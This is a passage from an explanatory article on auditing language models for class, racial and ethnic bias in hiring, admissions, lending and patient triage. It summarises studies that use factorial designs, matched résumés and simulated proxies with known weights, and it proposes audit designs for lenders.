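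These cues also remain in an application when the name is removed. An employer can delete a name without losing information it needs, but the school or university is part of the qualification, and a mortgage lender needs the property's location. How a model treats these details therefore matters even to firms that already hide names.

### Separating a school's prestige from its other features

The usual solution is a factorial design. The tester picks two or more features, finds a school for every combination of them, and gives the model the same application with each school in turn. Testing prestige and region takes four schools, one prestigious and one ordinary in each of two regions. The average gap between the prestigious schools and the ordinary ones is the effect of prestige. Region can't explain this gap, because each region has one school of each kind. Adding race as a third feature,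 with mostly Black schools and mostly White ones, doubles the number of schools to eight.

Training is harder to separate from prestige, since good teaching is one source of prestige. Evaluators could print the school's exam results on the application and vary them independently of its name, so that a famous school sometimes has mediocre results.

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) used a factorial design to separate the effect of a university's prestige from that of its country. Four fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, such as research jobs, scholarships and business loans. The credentials stayed the same while the university changed. The average scores were as follows.

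| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| **High prestige** | MIT: 7.758 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.525 |
| **Low prestige** | Framingham State: 7.467 | University of Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.447 |

The effect of prestige is half the difference between the two rows:

[(7.758 + 7.525) − (7.467 + 7.447)] / 2 = 0.185.

The same calculation on the columns gives a country effect of about 0.13. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters more than country.

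The four averages also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the models may have favoured MIT in particular. The other three universities were within 0.08 points of one another. The prestigious university led the ordinary one by 0.29 points in the American pair but only 0.08 in the Latin American pair. The gap between the prestigious Mexican university and the ordinary American one was 0.06 points, which chance could easily explain. Testing this explanation would require several universities in each cell, for the same reason that name studies need several surnames.

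The prestige effect was 0.28 points for business loans and 0.16 for research jobs. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which effect is larger. But an effect on loans is harder to justify, because the quality of a university's science teaching is weak evidence about whether a business will repay.

In another experiment, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache varied both the candidate's university and the journal that had published the candidate's paper. The MIT candidate scored 0.53 points higher than the Guayaquil candidate when the journal was little known, but only 0.15 higher when it was *Nature*. A *Nature* paper is strong evidence of ability, which leaves less for the university to add, much as in Phelps's formula. But scores for the *Nature* candidates were already close to 8, so there may have been less room for a gap.

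Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, compared universities in the same state to keep region roughly constant. They took ten recent articles from a leading science journal, removed the authors' names, and had GPT-4o-mini assess each one as an editor and as a reviewer. The invented author worked at Harvard or Bridgewater State, which are about 30 miles apart, or at Stanford or California State University, Stanislaus, which are about 90 miles apart. Across 402,500 responses, a less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The model rarely recommended rejecting these papers, which had already been published, so the effect on borderline work could be larger.

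Howell and colleagues argue that this kind of penalty is an error because the manuscripts were identical, so prestige carried no information about them. That is true inside the experiment, where they assigned affiliations at random, but the model had no information about the random assignment. A reviewer who can't inspect a laboratory might reasonably treat its reputation as some evidence that the data are sound. Identical manuscripts are enough to establish a decision effect, but showing that the effect is larger than the evidence justifies would take data on how often work from each university proves sound, among papers that look equally good.

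Some of the associations OpenAI's models make with prestige are wrong. Howell and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano make up 8,000 academic CVs. The model gave tenure far more often to academics at prestigious universities, but in reality tenure is more common at institutions that do less research.

Neither study tests family background directly, because a university partly reflects the applicant's own exam results and a professor's employer reflects a whole career. A secondary school that parents chose or paid for when the child was eleven is a much more direct cue to class, so a factorial test of secondary schools would be more useful here than another test of universities.

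### When a college signals race

A college can also indicate an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, as part of a larger experiment on how the rest of the prompt affects bias.

Karvonen and Marks first tested names. They gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked for a yes or no on whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. In simple prompts, the gap between the interview rates of Black and White applicants averaged under 2 percentage points for each of the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location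 and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, all four models favoured Black applicants, one of them by nearly 12 points.

In a further test, they removed the names and added one line to each résumé saying the applicant was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, so region was roughly balanced. The table shows the published results averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favours the Black name or the historically Black college.

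| Model | Share accepted, bare prompt → Meta context | Name gap, bare prompt | Name gap, Meta context | College gap, Meta context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% → 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% → 54% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% → 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | 7.6 |

In every model, a single line about an alumni network had at least 65% of the effect of a name and pronouns in the same context. Hiding names from these models would therefore have removed only part of the racial gap, perhaps very little.

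The anti-bias instructions did not prevent the college gap. The longest one prohibited assumptions based on "names, affiliations, or identity signals", which covers the alumni line, yet under it the gap was above average in all four models and reached 10.1 points for Gemma-3 12B. None of the four instructions mentioned social class, so there is even less reason to expect them to stop a model from using a class cue.

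Karvonen and Marks accept that the colleges differ in prestige and academic focus as well as in the racial makeup of their students, so race may not explain the gap between them. Prestige is an unlikely explanation, since Georgetown and Emory usually rank higher in national league tables and would have gained from it. Class is harder to rule out, because Georgetown and Emory draw many students from rich families, and a model that favoured applicants from poorer families would have produced the same gap. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence for race is that the college gap also shrank when they suppressed an internal representation of race, which they had derived from a separate set of prompts. A cleaner test would add colleges whose students are mostly White and mostly working-class.

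The commercial models behaved similarly with names. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. When the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, the gap was 4 points or less. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised it to about 5 to 8 points. Diversity language from Meta's careers page doesn't seem to explain the gap, which stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted that language.

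High acceptance rates may be part of the reason. A model that accepts 95% of résumés has few borderline cases, so the small effect of a name rarely changes its decision. The open models accepted fewer applicants when the prompt included company details, and the two whose acceptance rates fell sharply showed the largest gaps. This can't explain everything, because GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell only from about 75% to 59% while its racial gap grew from about 1 point to nearly 7. Anyone testing for class bias should still check how many applicants the model accepts, because a gap near zero is weak evidence of fairness when the model accepts almost everyone.

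### Family circumstances stated in the record

College applications in the United States often describe family circumstances openly, which makes admissions a good place to test class. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, generated 30,000 synthetic applicants whose grades, test scores and activities were related to family income roughly as they are in real data. Four small open models from 2024 (Qwen 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) admitted or rejected them at 60 real universities, over about five million prompts. Four variables signalled the family's status:

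- the ZIP code, the American equivalent of a postcode;
- whether the high school was public or private;
- whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver, which depends on family income;
- whether the applicant was a first-generation student, meaning that their parents had not completed college.

The models strongly favoured applicants from poorer families when the record stated the disadvantage outright. In prompts that did not give the university's exact acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9, depending on the model. First-generation status had a similar effect. Moving up one fifth of the academic ranking multiplied the odds by about 2.5 to 3.8, so in some models a fee waiver raised the odds more than that improvement did.

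ZIP code and school type had weak effects in the other direction. Each step up the five ZIP code income bands raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and applicants from private schools had a slight advantage. The ZIP code result is weak evidence that models which reward open hardship also favour wealth, because the analysis controlled for academic performance only in fifths. Within each fifth, applicants from richer areas would still tend to have slightly better scores, which could produce a small ZIP code advantage without any bias. The sample user prompt also told the models not to infer missing details, and a model would have to infer an applicant's wealth from a ZIP code. Testing matched pairs of applications with identical grades and different ZIP codes would remove the differences in academic performance.

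Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the preference for poorer applicants grew when the models had to explain their decisions, but their detailed results only partly support this. The explanations often cited hardship as a reason to admit someone, and the models were more likely to reverse an initial rejection for a poorer applicant than for a richer one. However, the odds ratios for fee waivers and first-generation status generally fell when the models gave explanations. The preference remained, but its average effect on decisions got smaller.

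Models showed the opposite preference in school counselling. For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues wrote 900 short descriptions of American pupils and had six models answer multiple-choice questions about each one as an experienced counsellor. They changed only the pupil's label, which was either just "a student", an economic status (low-income, working-class, middle-class or affluent), or one of ten groups defined by race and gender or by immigrant background. They scored the models' 243,000 answers from 1 to 4.

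When the description contained only the label, low-income pupils scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student on plans after graduation and affluent pupils scored 0.39 above, a gap of almost one point on a scale with a range of three. For college counselling, the gap was 0.89. The models also predicted that low-income and working-class parents would be less engaged with the school.

Adding average grades and attendance to the description reduced the average difference between students with one of the four class labels and the unlabelled student from 0.31 points to 0.08. We'd expect this from statistical discrimination, and it matches the result for surnames. But it did not hold for every model. With the same information, DeepSeek's reasoning model still differed from the unlabelled baseline by an average of 0.29 points across all the groups. GPT-5.2 showed very little bias throughout,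 while Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest differences between classes.

Low-income applicants may have gained in one study and lost in the other largely because the tasks differed. An admissions officer hands out places and may want to compensate for hardship, as British universities do with contextual offers. A counsellor's question about a pupil's likely career is closer to a forecast, and in America a forecast would be less accurate without family income. The studies also differ in their models and in the amount of information provided, so they can't show which factor matters most. They do show that a model's treatment of class in one task is a poor guide to its treatment of class in another. Adamczyk and colleagues used explicit labels, so their results don't show whether the same models would infer a pupil's class from a school or an address.

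### Neighbourhoods

Housing research has mostly looked at which addresses models suggest to people. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, using prompts that presented the user as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not mention race. For each race in each city, at least one model tended to recommend areas where more residents shared the user's race, even when the prompt gave no other details. Adding preferences about family life, budget or commuting usually increased the number of models that did this.

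In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of them poor, to Black users with family-oriented preferences. Other users with the same preferences mostly got suggestions on the richer North Side. The pattern varied considerably by city and partly reversed in Houston.

This is good evidence that models associate ZIP codes with race, but it shows them inferring the address from the person. To learn whether a model treats an address as evidence about a person, a tester has to change the address and see whether the decision changes.

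No published audit of a language model appears to test hiring or lending decisions by changing only the address. Mortgage studies come close. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair list the same county, one of ten in the US, but they differ in a name that suggests race. The mortgage prompt in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) states the applicant's race, income, loan size and debt, but gives no address. The admissions audit varied ZIP codes, but it also varied everything else in the profile.

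Research on human employers, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's test of random home addresses, offers a better model. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) covers 9,220 American job openings from 2016 and 2017. It used computer-generated résumés with randomly drawn characteristics, each listing an address, a university and a degree subject. A tester could give the same kind of résumés to a language model and estimate the effect of each feature separately.

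To test for class more cleanly, the tester would choose pairs of postcodes that differ in average income but are equally far from the workplace and have a similar ethnic mix. In a mortgage application, the tester would vary the applicant's current home address, not the address of the house that would secure the loan. As with surnames, the tester should also prompt the model for any information it has about each postcode. The most direct cue to family background would be a childhood address, which some applications for school-leavers' jobs contain.

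### Parents and other relatives

Relatives should be the easiest of these cues to interpret, because a parent's job is evidence of little besides family background. But there seem to be no published tests that change only a parent's occupation, or only whether a relative attended a particular university, and measure the effect on a model's decision.

The closest evidence concerns parents' education, and it is inconsistent. The models in the admissions audit favoured first-generation students. *FairCoder* (2025) gave models programming tasks about decisions such as college admission, and every model gave higher scores to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. The studies used different models as well as different tasks, so the tasks may not explain the conflicting results. If they do, a firm that has a model write its screening software could get a bias that would not appear if the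 same model read the applications itself.

A test of parental occupation could use the Tranter record and four jobs for the father.

| | Related to accountancy | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher status** | Chartered accountant | Surgeon |
| **Lower status** | Accounts clerk | Warehouse operative |

Everything else would stay the same. The difference between the rows would measure the effect of status, and the difference between the columns would measure any credit for growing up around the trade. Comparing only an accountant with a warehouse operative would mix the two effects. Each cell would need several jobs. Another copy would leave the father out, since British CVs rarely mention a parent's job and a model might mark down anyone who included it. The father's job would look more natural in a sentence of a personal statement than in a separate field. The tester would also run the set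 with strong, weak and missing grades, to see whether the father's job counts for less when there is better evidence.

An applicant whose mother graduated from the university making the decision could benefit from the alumni tie or from having a mother with a degree. To separate the two, the control applicant's mother should have graduated from an equally prestigious university elsewhere. Any remaining gap would be a preference for the university's own alumni families.

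The same kind of test could check whether a model uses a relative's criminal record as evidence about a person. One copy would mention a brother's conviction and the other an equally serious misfortune, such as a long illness. The conviction's relevance again depends on the job. It is irrelevant to a trainee accountant's ability, but security vetting for a few posts includes questions about close relatives, so the prompt would have to state which rules apply.

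### What remains after redaction

Employers who remove names from résumés usually leave in languages, hobbies and volunteering. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these details reveal in Singapore. They started with 100 résumés without names and added details that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, making 4,000 variants. A Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, while a Chinese candidate might speak Mandarin and Hokkien. Eighteen models then compared or scored the candidates for real job advertisements.

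The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored about as well when languages were the only detail left, so languages alone were enough for it to identify ethnicity. Its score fell to 0.13 when they were removed too. Because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, their test doesn't show how well the models could identify ethnicity from the other details without languages.

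The details also affected the outcomes. Candidates with Chinese or White markers generally ranked highest and those with Malay or Indian markers lowest. In head-to-head comparisons, the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models for reasons raised the average slightly, to 7.2, but the increase was not consistent across models.

When Tan and colleagues changed only the languages, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried. The models could have been reacting to ethnicity or to the usefulness of Mandarin in Singapore. The study excluded jobs that required a particular language, but an employer may still value a language that the advertisement doesn't mention.

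In *Beyond the Name*, a Sydney study, Chen and Xiao (2026) removed the ambiguity by giving every résumé the same language line, professional English. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a passage about community work, activities and interests, which more or less subtly suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models could name a background or answer that they couldn't tell.

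Overall, the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the passage was explicit. With the faintest hints, the rate ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69.0% for another, so a test that used only obvious clues would have missed this difference. Removing the language field would not have hidden these candidates' backgrounds.

Yet the backgrounds barely affected the scores. Across models, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This is another case in which a model can infer something about a person and give it almost no weight. The result also makes it more plausible that the models in the Singapore study were partly rewarding language skills, though the two studies covered different countries, jobs and models. The yes-or-no decisions are weaker evidence, because the résumés met every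 essential requirement and most models shortlisted everyone. Chen and Xiao found an apparently large bias only when they made the models pick one of two résumés, and it disappeared when they allowed ties.

Both studies concern ethnicity, but activities probably reveal class in the same way. Rowing, skiing and an unpaid internship suggest a wealthier family than a Saturday job in a supermarket does. The Sydney design could test this if the activities called for similar skills. For example, a rowing captain and a football captain have both led a team, so leadership would not explain why a model consistently preferred the rower for an accountancy traineeship.

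## Simulations in which the right weight of a cue is known

If a model approves fewer loans when a tester changes only the postcode, this matched-pair test cannot show whether the cause is prejudice or sound statistical discrimination. To tell them apart, the tester needs to know how much weight the postcode deserves as evidence, which real records rarely show.

One way to know the right weight of a cue is to simulate the people being judged. Researchers who write the rule that decides which simulated borrowers default know exactly how much a postcode adds to the other information. They can then work out how much reliance on it is warranted, meaning how far it should change decisions if prediction is all that matters. Wu and Xiao (2026) used this method to test four models in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, and ran the main comparison in August 2026. They simulated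 hospital patients, but the method would work for any ranking of people.

### How the audit works

Each prompt describes two patients, and the model has to choose which one to treat first. In the main version, a patient is a list of twelve numbers. Eight are task fields, such as a creatinine marker, which always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies. Every patient also belongs to one of two groups that don't appear in the prompt, and being in one of them raises the proxy values. The audit has four steps.

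1. Wu and Xiao decide how much the proxies add to true risk, which can be nothing.
2. They show the model eighty earlier patients with risk scores, followed by a new pair.
3. They replace one patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the first group, and then with those for the second group. The task fields and the other patient stay the same.
4. They calculate how much more often the model picks that patient with one set of values than with the other.

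They ran every version in both presentation orders, because some models favour the patient listed first and others the patient listed second. If a model picks the patient in both orders when that patient has the higher proxy values, but in only one order when the same patient has the lower values, the pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model's reliance on the proxies is the average over 99 pairs.

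Wu and Xiao compared this with two evidence references. The first is the true rule, which always picks the patient with the higher true risk. When the proxies add no information, replacing them never changes the rule's choice, so this reference is zero.

The model never sees the true rule, though, so the second reference uses only what the model has seen. It is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same eighty examples. The regression treats a risk score as a weighted sum of the fields plus noise, and starts from the assumption that each weight is probably fairly close to zero. Its best estimates are the weights that minimise

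Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + 0.25 × Σ (weight)².

The second term pulls the weights towards zero unless the examples support larger ones. The 0.25 is the noise variance (0.5²) divided by the variance of the starting assumption (1²). The regression has no information about which fields are proxies or whether any field is worthless.

The verdict depends on the 95% interval for the model's reliance minus a reference. If the whole interval is above zero, the model shows an excess. If the whole interval is below zero, the model shows a shortfall. If the interval includes zero, the verdict is "no resolved difference".

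### Worthless proxies and useful ones

The table gives the reliance, in percentage points, as the proxies went from accounting for none of the variation in risk to accounting for about a third.

| | Worthless | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True rule** | 0 | 6.1 | 17.2 | 27.3 |
| **Regression on the same examples** | 0 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
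| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.2 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25.3 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

With worthless proxies, all four models showed an excess of 21 to 29 points, while the regression's reliance was zero. As the proxies became useful, the regression's reliance rose by 23 points and the models' reliance hardly changed. Wu and Xiao summarised this with the slope of a line relating the model's reliance to the regression's. A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusts as much as the regression does, and 0 that it doesn't adjust at all. The slope was 0.05 when pooled over two sets of field names and the three models other than GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers vary from run to run, and a repeat measurement gave it a slope of 0.28.

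The results for DeepSeek's model show why auditors need a reference. Its reliance was 24 points when the regression's was 0, and 21 points when the regression's was 23. An auditor with only the matched pairs would see two similar decision effects and could not tell that the first is nearly all excess while the second is about right. The second is right only by luck, because the model's reliance barely changed when the regression's rose by 23 points.

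DeepSeek's figures call for some caution because the model gave different answers in the two presentation orders for 41% of unaltered pairs. Among pairs where its answers didn't depend on the order, the 24-point effect drops to under 3 points, so the proxies may have mattered mainly when the model would otherwise have chosen by position. In prompts without examples, the same restriction left an effect of 13 to 16 points in every model, so the general finding doesn't depend on these unstable answers. When Wu and Xiao tested DeepSeek and Qwen on two new generated populations, the excess also appeared in all 16 conditions with worthless proxies.

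Stating the scoring rule and its weights in the prompt did remove the excess. Sonnet applied them, and its reliance on the proxies fell to exactly zero. Wu and Xiao checked this only with six fields, but the result suggests that an employer with a fixed scoring formula should put it in the prompt.

### How the format and the field names matter

A model might rely on a number that predicts nothing because it treats any higher number as a sign of greater need. Wu and Xiao tested this by sorting each proxy's values into four bins and showing the bins either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both formats identify the same bins, but only the levels show which bins are higher. Wu and Xiao also renamed the proxies, replacing clinical names such as "inflammation composite" with social ones such as "neighborhood care access" and "occupation exposure score". All figures below are for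 worthless proxies.

| Model | Levels 1–4 | Arbitrary codes | Clinical names, no examples | Social names, no examples | Social names, eighty examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 19.7 | −1.0 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 22.7 | 7.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

Every model relied more on levels than on codes, though for DeepSeek's the difference could be chance. This matters for family background because institutions often turn postcodes into deprivation bands and incomes into brackets. Direction can't fully explain the reliance, since Qwen's model still showed a reliance of 10 points on arbitrary codes.

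*Robustness is Important* (2025) had already used simulated data with known weights to test whether irrelevant changes to the input alter a model's predictions. Wu and Xiao's hidden group adds a way to tell whether such changes favour one set of people over another.

When the prompt had no examples, the social names lowered reliance in all four models, by 7 to 21 points. The models may have learned to be cautious about social information, which would matter for how developers train them. But they may also have responded to what the names mean. The prompt defined higher values as more severe, whereas a higher "community health index" suggests a healthier neighbourhood.

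The lower reliance was not an improvement when the proxies did predict risk. In one such condition, the true rule's reliance was 10.1 points, while Sonnet's was too high with clinical names (17.2 points) and too low with social names (−0.5 points).

Showing Sonnet eighty past cases raised its reliance on worthless social proxies from −1.0 to 18.6 points, although the cases might have been expected to teach it that the proxies were irrelevant. Wu and Xiao then built a set of examples in which every proxy had exactly zero correlation with risk. Sonnet's reliance was still 15.7 points, compared with −1.0 for the regression.

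### A test on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real records of diabetes patients from American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The model chose which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The outcome rule, fitted to actual readmissions, used nine clinical fields and gave no weight to who paid for the patient's care or how the patient came to be admitted. Those two fields served as proxies for race, and Wu and Xiao replaced their values with ones typical of clinically similar patients from the other racial group, Black or White.

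Across 1,200 pairs, this changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average, and the regression's by 1.3. These small averages offer limited reassurance because most replacements left both values the same. Only 379 patients received a different value in either field, and just 42 moved into or out of the category for patients who pay for themselves or have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

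A second test switched every patient's payer from the private insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid. The outcome rule now gave Medicaid some weight, and the example scores reflected it. The switch made a difference of 10.4 points under the true rule, but it moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points.

This is the study's closest result to a test of class, and the model reacted to a sign of poverty about four times as strongly as the evidence supports. Payers have no natural order, so the explanation based on levels doesn't apply. Sonnet may have combined the examples with what it had learned in training about Medicaid patients' health. The result comes from one model and one pair of payers, and it concerns the patient's own income, not the parents'. The overreaction helped the Medicaid patient, who got the call sooner, but the same mistake in lending would probably hurt poorer applicants.

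### Why accuracy missed the errors

Developers often check a model by measuring its accuracy. In this audit, accuracy was how often the model picked the patient with the higher true risk, and it was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the cue.

Qwen's model got about 15 percentage points more pairs right with strong proxies than with worthless ones, mostly because the true ranking had moved closer to the answers the model was already giving. Wu and Xiao scored the choices it had made with worthless proxies against the new true ranking, and this alone produced 12 of the 15 points. The model had barely changed its answers, so the gain is little evidence that it had learned the proxies were now useful.

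A model can also be similarly accurate in two conditions while using a cue in opposite directions. With two different sets of examples, Sonnet misranked 27.3% and 25.8% of the same pairs, but its reliance on the worthless proxies was +10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other. Increasing the number of fields from six to eighteen made Sonnet less accurate in both versions of the task, but its reliance on the proxies rose from 15.7 to 23.2 points when the task fields measured distinct things and fell from 12.1 to −1.5 when they overlapped.

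### Other tests with a known answer

A shortfall can also come from declining to judge someone. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a game with two urns, one mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Another participant draws a chip from the chosen urn and reports its colour, and the model has to work out which urn it is. The reports are true 80% of the time. If the urns are equally likely and hold 70% and 30% red chips, a red report should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to

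0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

The prompt leaves out the 80% figure, so the model has to estimate the participant's reliability. An estimate of exactly 50% gives the report no weight.

Arnold and colleagues changed only the description of the participant. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 50% for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as White. Its other estimates showed slightly more trust in Black participants, averaging 85% against 81% for White participants. Across all sessions, the averages were 69% for Black participants and 78% for White participants. An audit that left out the 50% answers would therefore have found a small bias in favour of Black participants, the opposite of the overall result. The pattern varied across models, and Claude Opus 5 never answered 50%.

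The models couldn't have known the 80% figure, so it is hard to call any single estimate wrong. The firmer finding is that they gave identical reports different weights. At low reasoning effort, warning Luna that reports are sometimes inaccurate raised the share of 50% answers from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for White ones. Scoring the models over twelve rounds, and showing them each time whether the report was true, worked better. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Feedback may have helped here, while examples didn't in Wu and Xiao's audit, because the model had to learn only one number about one participant instead of twelve weights at once.

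*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Both read 26 statements about one group of animals, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about another, 9 of them favourable, then picked a teammate from one of the groups. The proportion of favourable statements was the same for both groups, so the researchers took an even split as the right answer. People chose the group with fewer statements 46% of the time, and nine models chose it 15% of the time on average. When the groups had equally many statements but different proportions, the four models tested usually picked the group with the higher proportion of favourable statements.

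Mai and colleagues treat the preference for the larger group as an error, but a careful statistician might share it. Someone who starts by assuming that groups are about half good and half bad should move further from that assumption after 26 statements than after 13. A standard way to express this assumption is to add five imaginary good acts and five bad ones to each record, which gives 23/36, or 64%, for the larger group and 14/23, or 61%, for the smaller. Mai and colleagues also tested a larger group with a slightly worse record, 16 good acts and 8 bad, and most models still preferred it. Under the same assumption, that group is also narrowly ahead of the smaller one, at 62% to 61%. So even with invented data, the right answer can depend on what the judge believed beforehand.

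Real data can also serve as the reference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' simulated survey answers with those of real people. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A model could produce part of this exaggeration by always giving each group's most common answer, which turns a modest difference between groups into a sharp one. An employer that used a model to guess how applicants from poorer families would behave could get similarly exaggerated answers.

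### Is the regression the right standard?

Wu and Xiao describe their regression as one possible learner, not the only correct one. It has an advantage because it is built on the correct assumption that risk is a weighted sum of the fields, and it is given the noise level of the scores. It still makes mistakes, and with eighteen fields its reliance on worthless proxies was −5.1 points. A doctor would expect an "inflammation composite" to matter, and a reference that included that expectation might give it a little more weight. But eighty fairly clean examples should outweigh most of that expectation, and the correct figure under the true rule is also zero. The excess reliance on worthless proxies is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of reference, which matters more for the smaller differences at other levels.

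A more serious doubt is that the audit may measure how badly models do regression rather than how they treat groups. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared nine methods and found that the language model was the only one whose accuracy fell as the data gained more fields. GPT-5.6 Terra also did worse with more fields. With six fields and eighty examples, it misranked 9% of pairs and its reliance on worthless proxies was 6.6 points. With twelve fields, it misranked 33% and its reliance was 29.3 points. When a model can't work out the pattern, it may treat every high number as bad. This would still affect people with high values, but the remedy might be to give the model fewer fields or a proper statistical tool.

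We also can't tell from Wu and Xiao's audit whether people would do any better, because it included no human judges. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared the weight a judge gives each cue with how well the cue predicts the outcome. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies this method to language models and cites a review of many such studies showing that human judges systematically misweight cues.

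The medical setting limits how far these results apply to class. The admissions and counselling studies suggest that a model may treat disadvantage differently from one task to the next. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat the Tranter application, although the effect of ordered levels could appear in any record that contains them.

Finally, a model could match the regression perfectly and still act unlawfully or unfairly, since exact statistical discrimination would pass this audit. *PopResume* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, separates the effect of a protected characteristic that runs through education and work experience, which it treats as permissible, from the effect that runs through names and addresses, which it does not. By that standard, a model should not use an address even if it predicts job performance. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025),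 in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, likewise separate questions of fact about groups from questions of value, and an evidence reference covers only questions of fact.

### Building the audit for a lender

Adapting this audit to schools and postcodes in lending would not be hard. The task fields (credit score, income, loan amount, and loan amount relative to the house's value) could come from the mortgage applications in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. The hidden group would be family background, better-off or poorer, and it would affect two proxies, the applicant's secondary school and current home postcode.

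The tester would write a rule for the risk of default, keeping the school's weight at zero while raising the postcode's weight from zero in steps. This would show whether the model can distinguish a useful cue from a useless one that points to the same families. To separate the two effects, the tester would have to replace the school and the postcode separately as well as together.

Suppose a model approves 70% of applicants when given the postcodes of better-off families, and 58% of the same applicants when given the postcodes of poorer families. Its reliance on postcode is 12 percentage points. If the regression's approval rate changes by 5 points under the same swap, the model's excess reliance is 7 points, provided the interval for the difference excludes zero.

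The tester should show each area in several formats, such as a deprivation score, a band from 1 to 5 and an arbitrary code. With real postcodes, a model may use information about an area that the regression can't capture from eighty loans. Invented postcodes avoid this problem, whereas real ones would require a reference based on real repayment records.

Those records have gaps. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a real lender and had risk information for every applicant but repayments only for funded loans, so a reference fitted to those loans could be wrong about the rejected applicants. Lenders may not collect applicants' race, so the audit estimated it from names and locations. An audit of family background would do better to ask a sample of borrowers what their parents did for a living, since a surname is a weak guide to it.

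The audit's prompt also has to match the one the lender uses. In a separate test, leaving out the proxy fields made Sonnet's reliance look about 14 points lower than it was, and using the other set of field names made it look about 8 points lower.

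## Why audits of the same model disagree

Audits can contradict each other even when they test the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes one study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favoured women when choosing among job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time. The difference must come from how the researchers asked, because the models were the same in both cases. Several teams have now run experiments on the tests themselves.

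### Do different cues measure the same thing?

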